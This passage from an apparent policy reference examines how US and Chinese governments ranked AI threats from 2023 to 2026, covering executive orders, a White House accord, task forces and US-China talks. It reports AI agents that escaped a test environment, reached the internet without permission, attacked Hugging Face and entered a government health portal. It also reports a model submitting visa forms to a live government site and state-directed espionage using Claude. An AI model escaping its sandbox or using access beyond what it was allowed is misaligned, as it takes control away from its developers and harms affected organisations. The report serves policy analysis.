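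These explanations are partly compatible. OpenAI chose the test, the training and the level of monitoring, so it can be legally responsible for an attack that its models carried out against its wishes. But the explanations lead to different priorities. If misalignment was the main cause, governments should worry more as models become more capable, whereas ordinary safety rules might remove much of the danger if the main cause was careless testing. The incident only partly meets the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, and OpenAI failed to stop them while it was unaware of them, but it began shutting down the test runs on the day it understood the alert. OpenAI described the episode as a sign that loss-of-control incidents are possible.

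### The same kind of tool in a state's hands

A similar attack, reported eight months earlier in November 2025, had raised a different main concern. Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. It assessed "with high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state.

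Anthropic could observe the accounts, the instructions and Claude's replies. In its public report, it used these to describe the targets, the stages of the operation and how people and AI divided the work, but it did not give the evidence connecting the accounts to the Chinese state. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own systems and compare with those of known groups. Without them, outsiders had to take the attribution largely on trust.

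Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding evidence, since attackers can learn from published evidence how to avoid detection, and the company said it had coordinated with the authorities. It had also publicly supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so the finding suited its position. The finding could still be right, but a government that used it to justify spending against China would want to check it independently.

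The two cases suggest that the amount of work an AI does is a poor guide to the type of threat. Claude did nearly all the work in the espionage campaign, but if Anthropic is right, people working for a rival state selected the victims, so the campaign still counts as misuse by that state. In the other case, nobody selected Hugging Face as a target. From inside a victim's network, both attacks might appear as thousands of rapid automated actions with no visible human. The instructions given to the AI would distinguish them, and the developer has those if the attackers use a model on its servers, but not if they run an open-weight model on their own machines.

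### What governments learn late

Even when an AI accesses a government's own systems, the government may depend on the developer to tell it. In June 2026 OpenAI's AI gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least a month later, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after the discovery.

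Suppose Australian ministers had met in late August to divide a security budget between foreign hackers and uncontrolled AI. They would have known about Hugging Face, but not that something comparable had happened to one of their own public services. If officials had found traces of the access, they might reasonably have suspected a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. The developer had information that could have changed the ministers' decision, but it arrived too late for that meeting.

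The United States had a similar experience between May and August, when an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and made it public in October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Officials processed none of the applications, and the department said nobody had compromised its systems. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's admission may have encouraged both companies to check their own records, in which case the cluster of reports shows more disclosure but not necessarily more incidents.

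### Making reports compulsory

After the visa case, the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, and Clayton said the task force was considering a legal duty to report them. In Congress, 11 AI bills had passed through committee by mid-September, one of them with a reporting requirement, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

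Two representatives had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "structured testing". It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which seems to have prompted it, because the attack began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

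Anthropic has drafted its own bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The largest developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of certain grave harms. The government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it seemed likely to soon cause a disaster, defined as over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The leading developers have disclosed no incident that caused harm on that scale. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

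A reporting deadline that runs from the date of discovery helps only after a developer has noticed something. A 15-day limit would have brought the Medicare notice forward, unless OpenAI made its discovery in the last days of August, but it would not have shortened the months before that discovery. It would have changed little about OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, which came a day after the company made the connection. A duty to report near misses might have done more. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, so a report within 15 days would have reached the government about a month before the attack. Officials might have ignored it, as OpenAI's staff did not act on the alert in June.

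To help governments rank threats, reports would also need to explain causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to search a model's training data for earlier incidents of the same kind and test how removing parts of that data changes the model's behaviour. This could help distinguish a model's tendencies from the effects of a badly designed test. The August investigation had no mandate to make that distinction.

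Compulsory reports would still give a lopsided picture, because American developers would have to describe their own accidents while Chinese laboratories, and criminals running open-weight models, would report nothing to the US government. An official who only counted reports could conclude that accidents at American companies were the main danger. Allies might learn even less, because both bills would send reports to American departments. If an AI system entered another Australian government portal, the Australian government would still depend on the developer or the US government to tell it.

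## The United States government, 2023 to 2026

The US government, whose departments would receive those reports, has changed its main concern about AI. Under President Joe Biden, its strictest rule for AI developers covered their models' dangerous capabilities. President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, made a lead over China the top priority. In 2026 his administration also began to act against AI-enabled hacking and, after the summer's incidents, against AI systems that enter computer networks without permission. The reasons for these changes are less clear than their timing.

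### Tests for dangerous capabilities

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It begins with a long, unranked list of possible harms: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, job loss, weaker competition and risks to national security. Most of these are everyday harms, but the order's main demand on developers was much narrower. Companies that built the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department how those models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. A legal summary on JD Supra called this binding duty perhaps the most important part of the order in the short term.

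The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) reports that the order defines these as models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. They must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two are forms of misuse and the third is a step towards loss of control. None of them depends on a particular enemy. The same administration had already responded to the threat from rival states by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the duties it placed on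 American developers concerned what their own models could do.

The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, was the government's testing body. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not make the test results public and did not cover every frontier developer. The government could demand test results from any company with a qualifying model, but it could examine the models themselves only if the company agreed.

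The arrangement was also fragile because it rested on an executive order. Such an order directs how agencies use the powers and money they already have, and the next president can revoke it by signing another.

### A lead over China

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending its reporting requirement. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on "removing barriers to American leadership" in AI, which required officials to write a plan. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration then renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*.

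The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the accompanying White House (2025) announcement, and he also wanted the world to keep running on American technology. That aim favours selling AI abroad, whereas a government that mainly wanted to deny AI to a rival might sell less of it. Even a government that puts the rival first still has to decide whether winning means spreading its own technology or keeping AI from the rival.

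Most of the plan concerns obstacles to building and using AI. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, reports that it included another attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. The plan also recommended that the standards agency remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks. Because the plan was a set of recommendations to federal agencies, it imposed no duty on developers. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, wrote on the day of the plan's release that its value would depend on later orders and on what the agencies did.

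The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan, but some of the work continued under other names. Steptoe finds passages on monitoring unforeseen risks, on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Bullock welcomed a section on testing frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the renamed centre kept a role in these evaluations and gained one in the government's response to AI incidents. Officials had evidently not dismissed the risk of dangerous capabilities, but they had stopped requiring companies to report on them.

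### What the intelligence agencies told Congress

On 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the American intelligence agencies' joint annual threat assessment to Congress. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. She expected AI to accelerate cyberattacks by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs, and warned that it could help to design weapons. She also said that humans must stay in control of AI, including machines that might act on their own against the interests of Americans. Her statement covered the rival-state threat, misuse and loss of control, but she didn't say which was the worst or how likely any of them was.

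AI appeared late in the statement, after migration, drug trafficking, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. Gabbard explained that the agencies had followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. The order of topics is therefore poor evidence of what intelligence analysts feared most. If the White House cited the assessment to justify its ranking, it would be relying partly on its own priorities.

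The assessment had changed since Biden's last full year in office. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three editions. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments might use AI for surveillance, repression and fake content. In 2025 they pointed to China's strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 and to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield. The 2026 edition gives AI much more space but hardly mentions election interference or disinformation. According to Defense One, Republicans and the Trump administration had spent two years dismantling efforts against misinformation, including an office in the State Department.

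American allies were still interested in the subject. The day before Gabbard's testimony, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare" to a new level. The Delphi study and the IST survey both found that experts still worried about it. Nothing suggests that the danger had shrunk by March 2026, so the administration's priorities probably explain why it nearly disappeared from the assessment.

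One example from the hearing shows how a criminal case can be treated as evidence against a rival. Gabbard said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. She named no country, but Defense One says China ran the operation.

### Anthropic as a security risk

In 2026 the Trump administration twice acted against Anthropic, one of the four companies that had received large awards from the Pentagon's AI office. If the administration had cared only about staying ahead of China, it would presumably have wanted the country's strongest developers to sell as widely as possible.

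The Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). The two had quarrelled early that year over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, especially for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon apparently objected that a private company could restrict how the armed forces used a tool, not that the models might escape control. Of the five candidates, this comes closest to concentration of power. But the same dispute could support the opposite worry, since a government with no such limits would have more power over its own citizens.

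In the second case, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service mentions this in its briefing of 9 July, and The Korea Times describes the ban as temporary. Criminals and foreign spies could both misuse such a model, so the ban is consistent with either being the government's main concern. Unlike a speech, though, the ban held back a leading American product while it lasted.

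The ban also seemed inconsistent with the administration's general policy. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump had asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. He also told officials to set up a secret process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a clearinghouse for agencies to pool information about AI-related vulnerabilities. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury, which was to lead the clearinghouse, had not specifically asked for any in its 2027 budget.

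The Congressional Research Service sees this order as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security. It uses "safety" for work such as building human values into a model, and "security" for protection from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The distinction affects which incidents the policy can prevent. A review of cyber capabilities might show that a model is good at breaking into networks, but not necessarily that it would do so without being instructed to. The July attack on Hugging Face began during a developer's own test, before any release that would have triggered the 30-day review.

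Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. It also required the systems they adopted to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Control was therefore part of the administration's policy before the summer's incidents, at least for the government's own AI.

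### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether AI itself concerned him. He said no, and that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States failed to win. He put the American lead over China at about a year, according to ABP Live's *'AI Could Kill Us...'*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Two days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. It was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules, according to Scribner (2026), *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

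Yet 15 days later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company would work with outside auditors, set up an internal team to monitor what its AI could do, and form an independent committee to supervise the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

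On the same day, Trump signed an order adopting "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability, but American documents written after September can use it for an ordinary chatbot. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes the change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

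On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, who had succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026) and to protect Americans' interests. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Hindustan Times adds Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and two outside participants, the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

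The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to report to Trump. The report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. Michael is designing the system developers will use to report incidents, while Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, oversee the accord. Other groups deal with critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

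They also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The June order was narrower and concentrated on cyber capabilities. Sacks leads the council that will write the study, according to Asianet Newsable, and it will consult experts who include Nobel laureates. A month earlier, he said he thought fears of AI's threat to humanity were overblown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. His views need not decide the outcome, but the council will probably need strong evidence to rank loss of control as the top threat.

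Clayton spoke about rivals more broadly than Trump did. After the meeting he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical abilities in AI and that the United States had to stay ahead of them. He also worried about espionage against AI companies and misuse of open models. The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, has a similar list of threats. Its founding memorandum commits it to protecting American leadership from misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and individuals or companies that break the law, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These are all actors that a prosecutor could charge or a government could sanction. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes fits the list only if someone at the company has broken the law.

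Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections of 3 November. The following weekend, *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. He replied that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails. He was open to working with Democrats on them, provided that regulation did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He claimed that China had no guardrails, but it has binding rules for AI services.

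The accord's signatories met members of the Force again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for the controls should be in place, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review its compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should monitor the alignment of models and stop them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". That description fits what happened to Hugging Face in July. The administration had avoided the phrase "AI safety" in 2025, but it now asked companies to guard against a form of loss of control.

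### The case for putting the rival first

The administration argues that someone will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only change who has it first. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", Trump told *60 Minutes*, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He added that the disadvantage for the United States would be enormous. In a post quoted in Financial Express' *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'*, Sacks likewise wrote that the pause Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren wanted "would hand the frontier to China".

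In this account, the other dangers are either manageable or exaggerated. Trump has called the fear that AI will take over the world a hoax, and he wrote in September that the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with bad conduct. He also expects AI to contribute as much as a quarter of the American economy, which would make any delay expensive. In the table at the start of this reference, he would put *p*, the probability that the rival is the worst danger, close to 1, and the harm from racing into a loss of control far below 80.

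*Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His critics dispute both numbers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that competition should never justify recklessness, and he wanted the government's help coordinating with other countries. Courts are a weak answer to damage on that scale because they mostly act after the harm, and few companies could pay for it.

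Critics can also cite Trump's own estimate that the United States leads China by a year. In November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He called this a very substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if they had all waited six weeks, they would have used up only about an eighth of the one-year lead over China. The administration could reply that the lead can't be measured that precisely, and that one delay may lead to another. The two sides would then be arguing about the length of a pause and the size of the lead, which they could at least try to estimate.

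Other critics accept the aim of staying ahead but doubt the means. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is more hopeful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust will also require the government and other groups to take part.

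### A changed ranking or a longer list

A government can add a danger to its list without changing how it ranks the others. The ranking changes when the government gives up something it wanted for addressing one danger in order to address another. Its demands on companies show these trade-offs better than its speeches do.

| Date | Decision | What it asked of developers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
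| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Report red-team results for the most powerful models | Yes |
| January 2025 | Revocation of that order | Nothing | – |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Nothing directly | – |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Give the government 30 days to examine new models | No |
| By early July 2026 | Suspension of an Anthropic model | Stop access to it | Yes |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |

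By this standard, the ranking of AI threats changed in January 2025. The government stopped requiring reports on the dangerous capabilities of American models because it thought that such requirements slowed American companies down. Biden had already treated rival states as a threat by limiting chip sales, but countering them now took precedence when it conflicted with guarding against dangerous capabilities.

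Most of what followed in 2026 looks like additions that a government could accept while still putting the rival first. The June order and the accord deal with cyberattacks and uncontrolled models, but neither obliges a company to slow down, and the order came with no new money. In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, which need not make either country give up any lead it has. The suspension of Anthropic's model is the exception, because the government accepted a commercial loss to prevent a danger from an American product, but the suspension was temporary and covered one company.

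Trump's remark about guardrails does not change the ranking of threats, since he would accept them only if they did not put the United States behind. A law like the one Amodei proposed on 30 November would be a better sign of a new ranking. It would let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and would bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. On the same day, Amodei backed three bills that members of Congress were trying to add to a defence bill. These would tighten restrictions on exports of advanced technology such as AI chips. Congress could pass them without choosing between the two dangers, because they would strengthen the policy against the rival.

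### Three explanations

New evidence may explain some of the changes, but not the one in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, before his officials could have reviewed much evidence, and six months later his own plan still warned of new national security risks from the most powerful models. New evidence is a better explanation for the changes in 2026. The June order came when the government was worried enough about one model's cyber capabilities to suspend that model, and the accord came 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The White House's wording in December closely matches that attack. But the evidence did not determine the response. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down, while Trump, who knew of the same attack, called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. RAND's players in Two Moonshots had disagreed in much the same way over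 identical facts.

A change of party and advisers explains January 2025 much better. The new president had different priorities and acted on them at once. The change also explains the treatment of disinformation, which Republicans had come to see as a pretext for censorship. It cannot explain why policy moved again in 2026, under the same president and party. Sacks left his post as AI adviser in March, which may have made the June order easier to issue. But he still leads the council of science advisers, and Trump was repeating his arguments in September.

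Pressure from industry and the public remains. In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wanted more government oversight, but the result was a promise that companies would oversee themselves. But a president worried about growth had good reason to reject a pause, whatever he thought of China. Technology investment accounted for more than a third of American growth in the second quarter of 2026, the bank ING reported, and share prices slipped on 14 September at the prospect of a slower expansion.

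Voters pushed in the opposite direction. Many opposed new data centres and feared for their jobs and their children's education, and AI had become a liability for Republicans before the election. Trump announced the Force a month before the vote and softened his language on guardrails within days of losing it. The timing suggests that public opinion affected at least his tone. However, many voters worried about everyday harm, while the accord's controls address hacking by uncontrolled models. The summer's incidents are the more obvious reason for those controls. The election campaign and the incidents fell in the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

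## China's ranking and its talks with the United States

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about what could go wrong with AI but differ over how to frame the risks and which to put first (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Chinese officials seldom rank the dangers outright, so outsiders have to infer the order from technical guidance, officials' essays, President Xi Jinping's speeches and the rules that Chinese companies must obey.

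### The safety frameworks

On 15 September 2025 TC260, China's standards body for cybersecurity, and the national computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. They worked under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI, with help from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework covers nearly thirty risks and is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, argue that it was written mainly for Chinese officials and developers. It was released at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of at the United Nations a week later, and the previous edition had led to a draft list of technical standards within four months. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese experts fear than a diplomatic statement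 would be.

The framework's first edition, in 2024, mentioned an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control only as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second edition made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies. It also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Another passage, quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), warned that a future AI might suddenly become far more intelligent, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control".

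The list of thirty risks is not a ranking, and China's binding rules suggest different priorities. Sheehan and Singer found that the main reason for those rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons. They did not expect this to change. They also judged that the government gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both speeches and practice.

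The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), was published on 14 September 2026 and has a similar tension. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. A page later, the framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first task". According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the framework also lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI. An American official would probably call that a trade dispute, but including it in a safety document makes American chip policy one of the dangers that AI safety work is supposed to reduce.

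### The security minister's order

Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September 2026. The essay listed political dangers first, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen wrote that hostile forces use AI-generated text, video and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which directly threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He turned next to cyberattacks and named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as sources of new risk, Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports. He then covered foreign espionage, Chinese users who type sensitive data into foreign chatbots, foreign restrictions on technology, laws that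 lag behind events, and warfare. Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction.

Most of these dangers are forms of misuse, but Chen usually had a foreign culprit in mind, so they also count as threats from rival states. He therefore asked for stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and new laws, as well as more Chinese research into chips and software. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". This wording commits officials to both but leaves open how much development they should give up for safety.

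Chen's order partly reflects his job. His agency catches spies and subversives, so it can be expected to rank them near the top, much as Gabbard's testimony in Washington followed her president's priorities. He has also worried about political stability for some time. Liu reports in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* that Chen called online rumours the most prevalent hazard in an earlier article for the same regulator's journal. In September 2025 he described foreign suppression of China's cyber industry as the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity, according to *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025). Trivium China (2026) summarises an essay from April 2026 in which he sorted the threats to China into six categories, including subversion, separatism and the technology contest. AI was not a separate category, although its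 use in the war with Iran had clearly alarmed him. By that September he was devoting a whole essay to AI and worrying about particular models.

Xi has put more stress on loss of control. In June 2026 he warned of it explicitly, and in July he said that countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. His language is compatible with Chen's. Sheehan and Singer observe that if AI escaped human control it would also escape the Communist Party's, and Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve that control. For the Party, a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions and an agent that ignores its operators are both failures of control. The remedies differ, since a content filter will not stop an agent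 from copying itself to another server. But treating both as failures of control may explain how loss of control could join the list without displacing other threats.

### Why AI became more urgent

Until recently Chinese policymakers concentrated on immediate harms such as deepfakes and dangers to children, AFP reported in Hürriyet Daily News. Tse told the agency that AI had become a higher priority because of sudden gains in capability, well-known incidents that served as warnings, and the speed at which AI was automating its own development. In September Calif, a small security company in California, showed that it could build a worm with AI's help for WeChat, the app that over 800 million people in China use for messages, payments and business. The worm could take over an account within seconds, and the victim would see only an incoming call from a contact.

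China's concern about losing control of AI appears to predate the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026, two months before the attack, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and they reserved final decisions for users. Xi's June warning also came before the attack. The attack may have sharpened the concern. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance against models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. By then China had begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse believes would be the first in the world.

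This does not imply that Beijing shares some American researchers' fear of human extinction. Tse said Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, a technology with great benefits that governments can manage through regulation. An official with that view can want stronger controls on agents and still see no reason to slow their development.

### Security as a pretext

Many in Beijing also suspect that appeals to safety serve American interests. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that Beijing worries about other countries citing security as a reason to hold back Chinese technology. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

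The suspicion has some basis. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, and he supported limits on chip exports. Seen from Beijing, such a proposal would keep China behind while American companies take their time. The Foreign Ministry rejected this remedy, answering that "narratives of threat" only disrupt international governance. But its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, acknowledged the danger the next day when he called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

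A government that wants to develop AI quickly for its own reasons can also use this suspicion of its rival as an excuse to refuse limits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason was the real one. American officials do much the same when they argue that China would exploit any pause.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, before Trump returned to office, President Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The commitment was narrow and probably easy to make, since neither leader had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine.

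After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's government announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House did not confirm the agreement, though Trump acknowledged that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. The Center for Strategic and International Studies saw little sign of progress.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced an agreement that both governments acknowledged. Late on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology.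 But China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the plan more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about the countries' differences. The plan included no commitment to slow down,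 as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. AI was one of several topics in the speech, which also covered lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The speech's general aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In public, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.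 Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff (2026). This more general remark could cover a military agreement, but it does not mention one.

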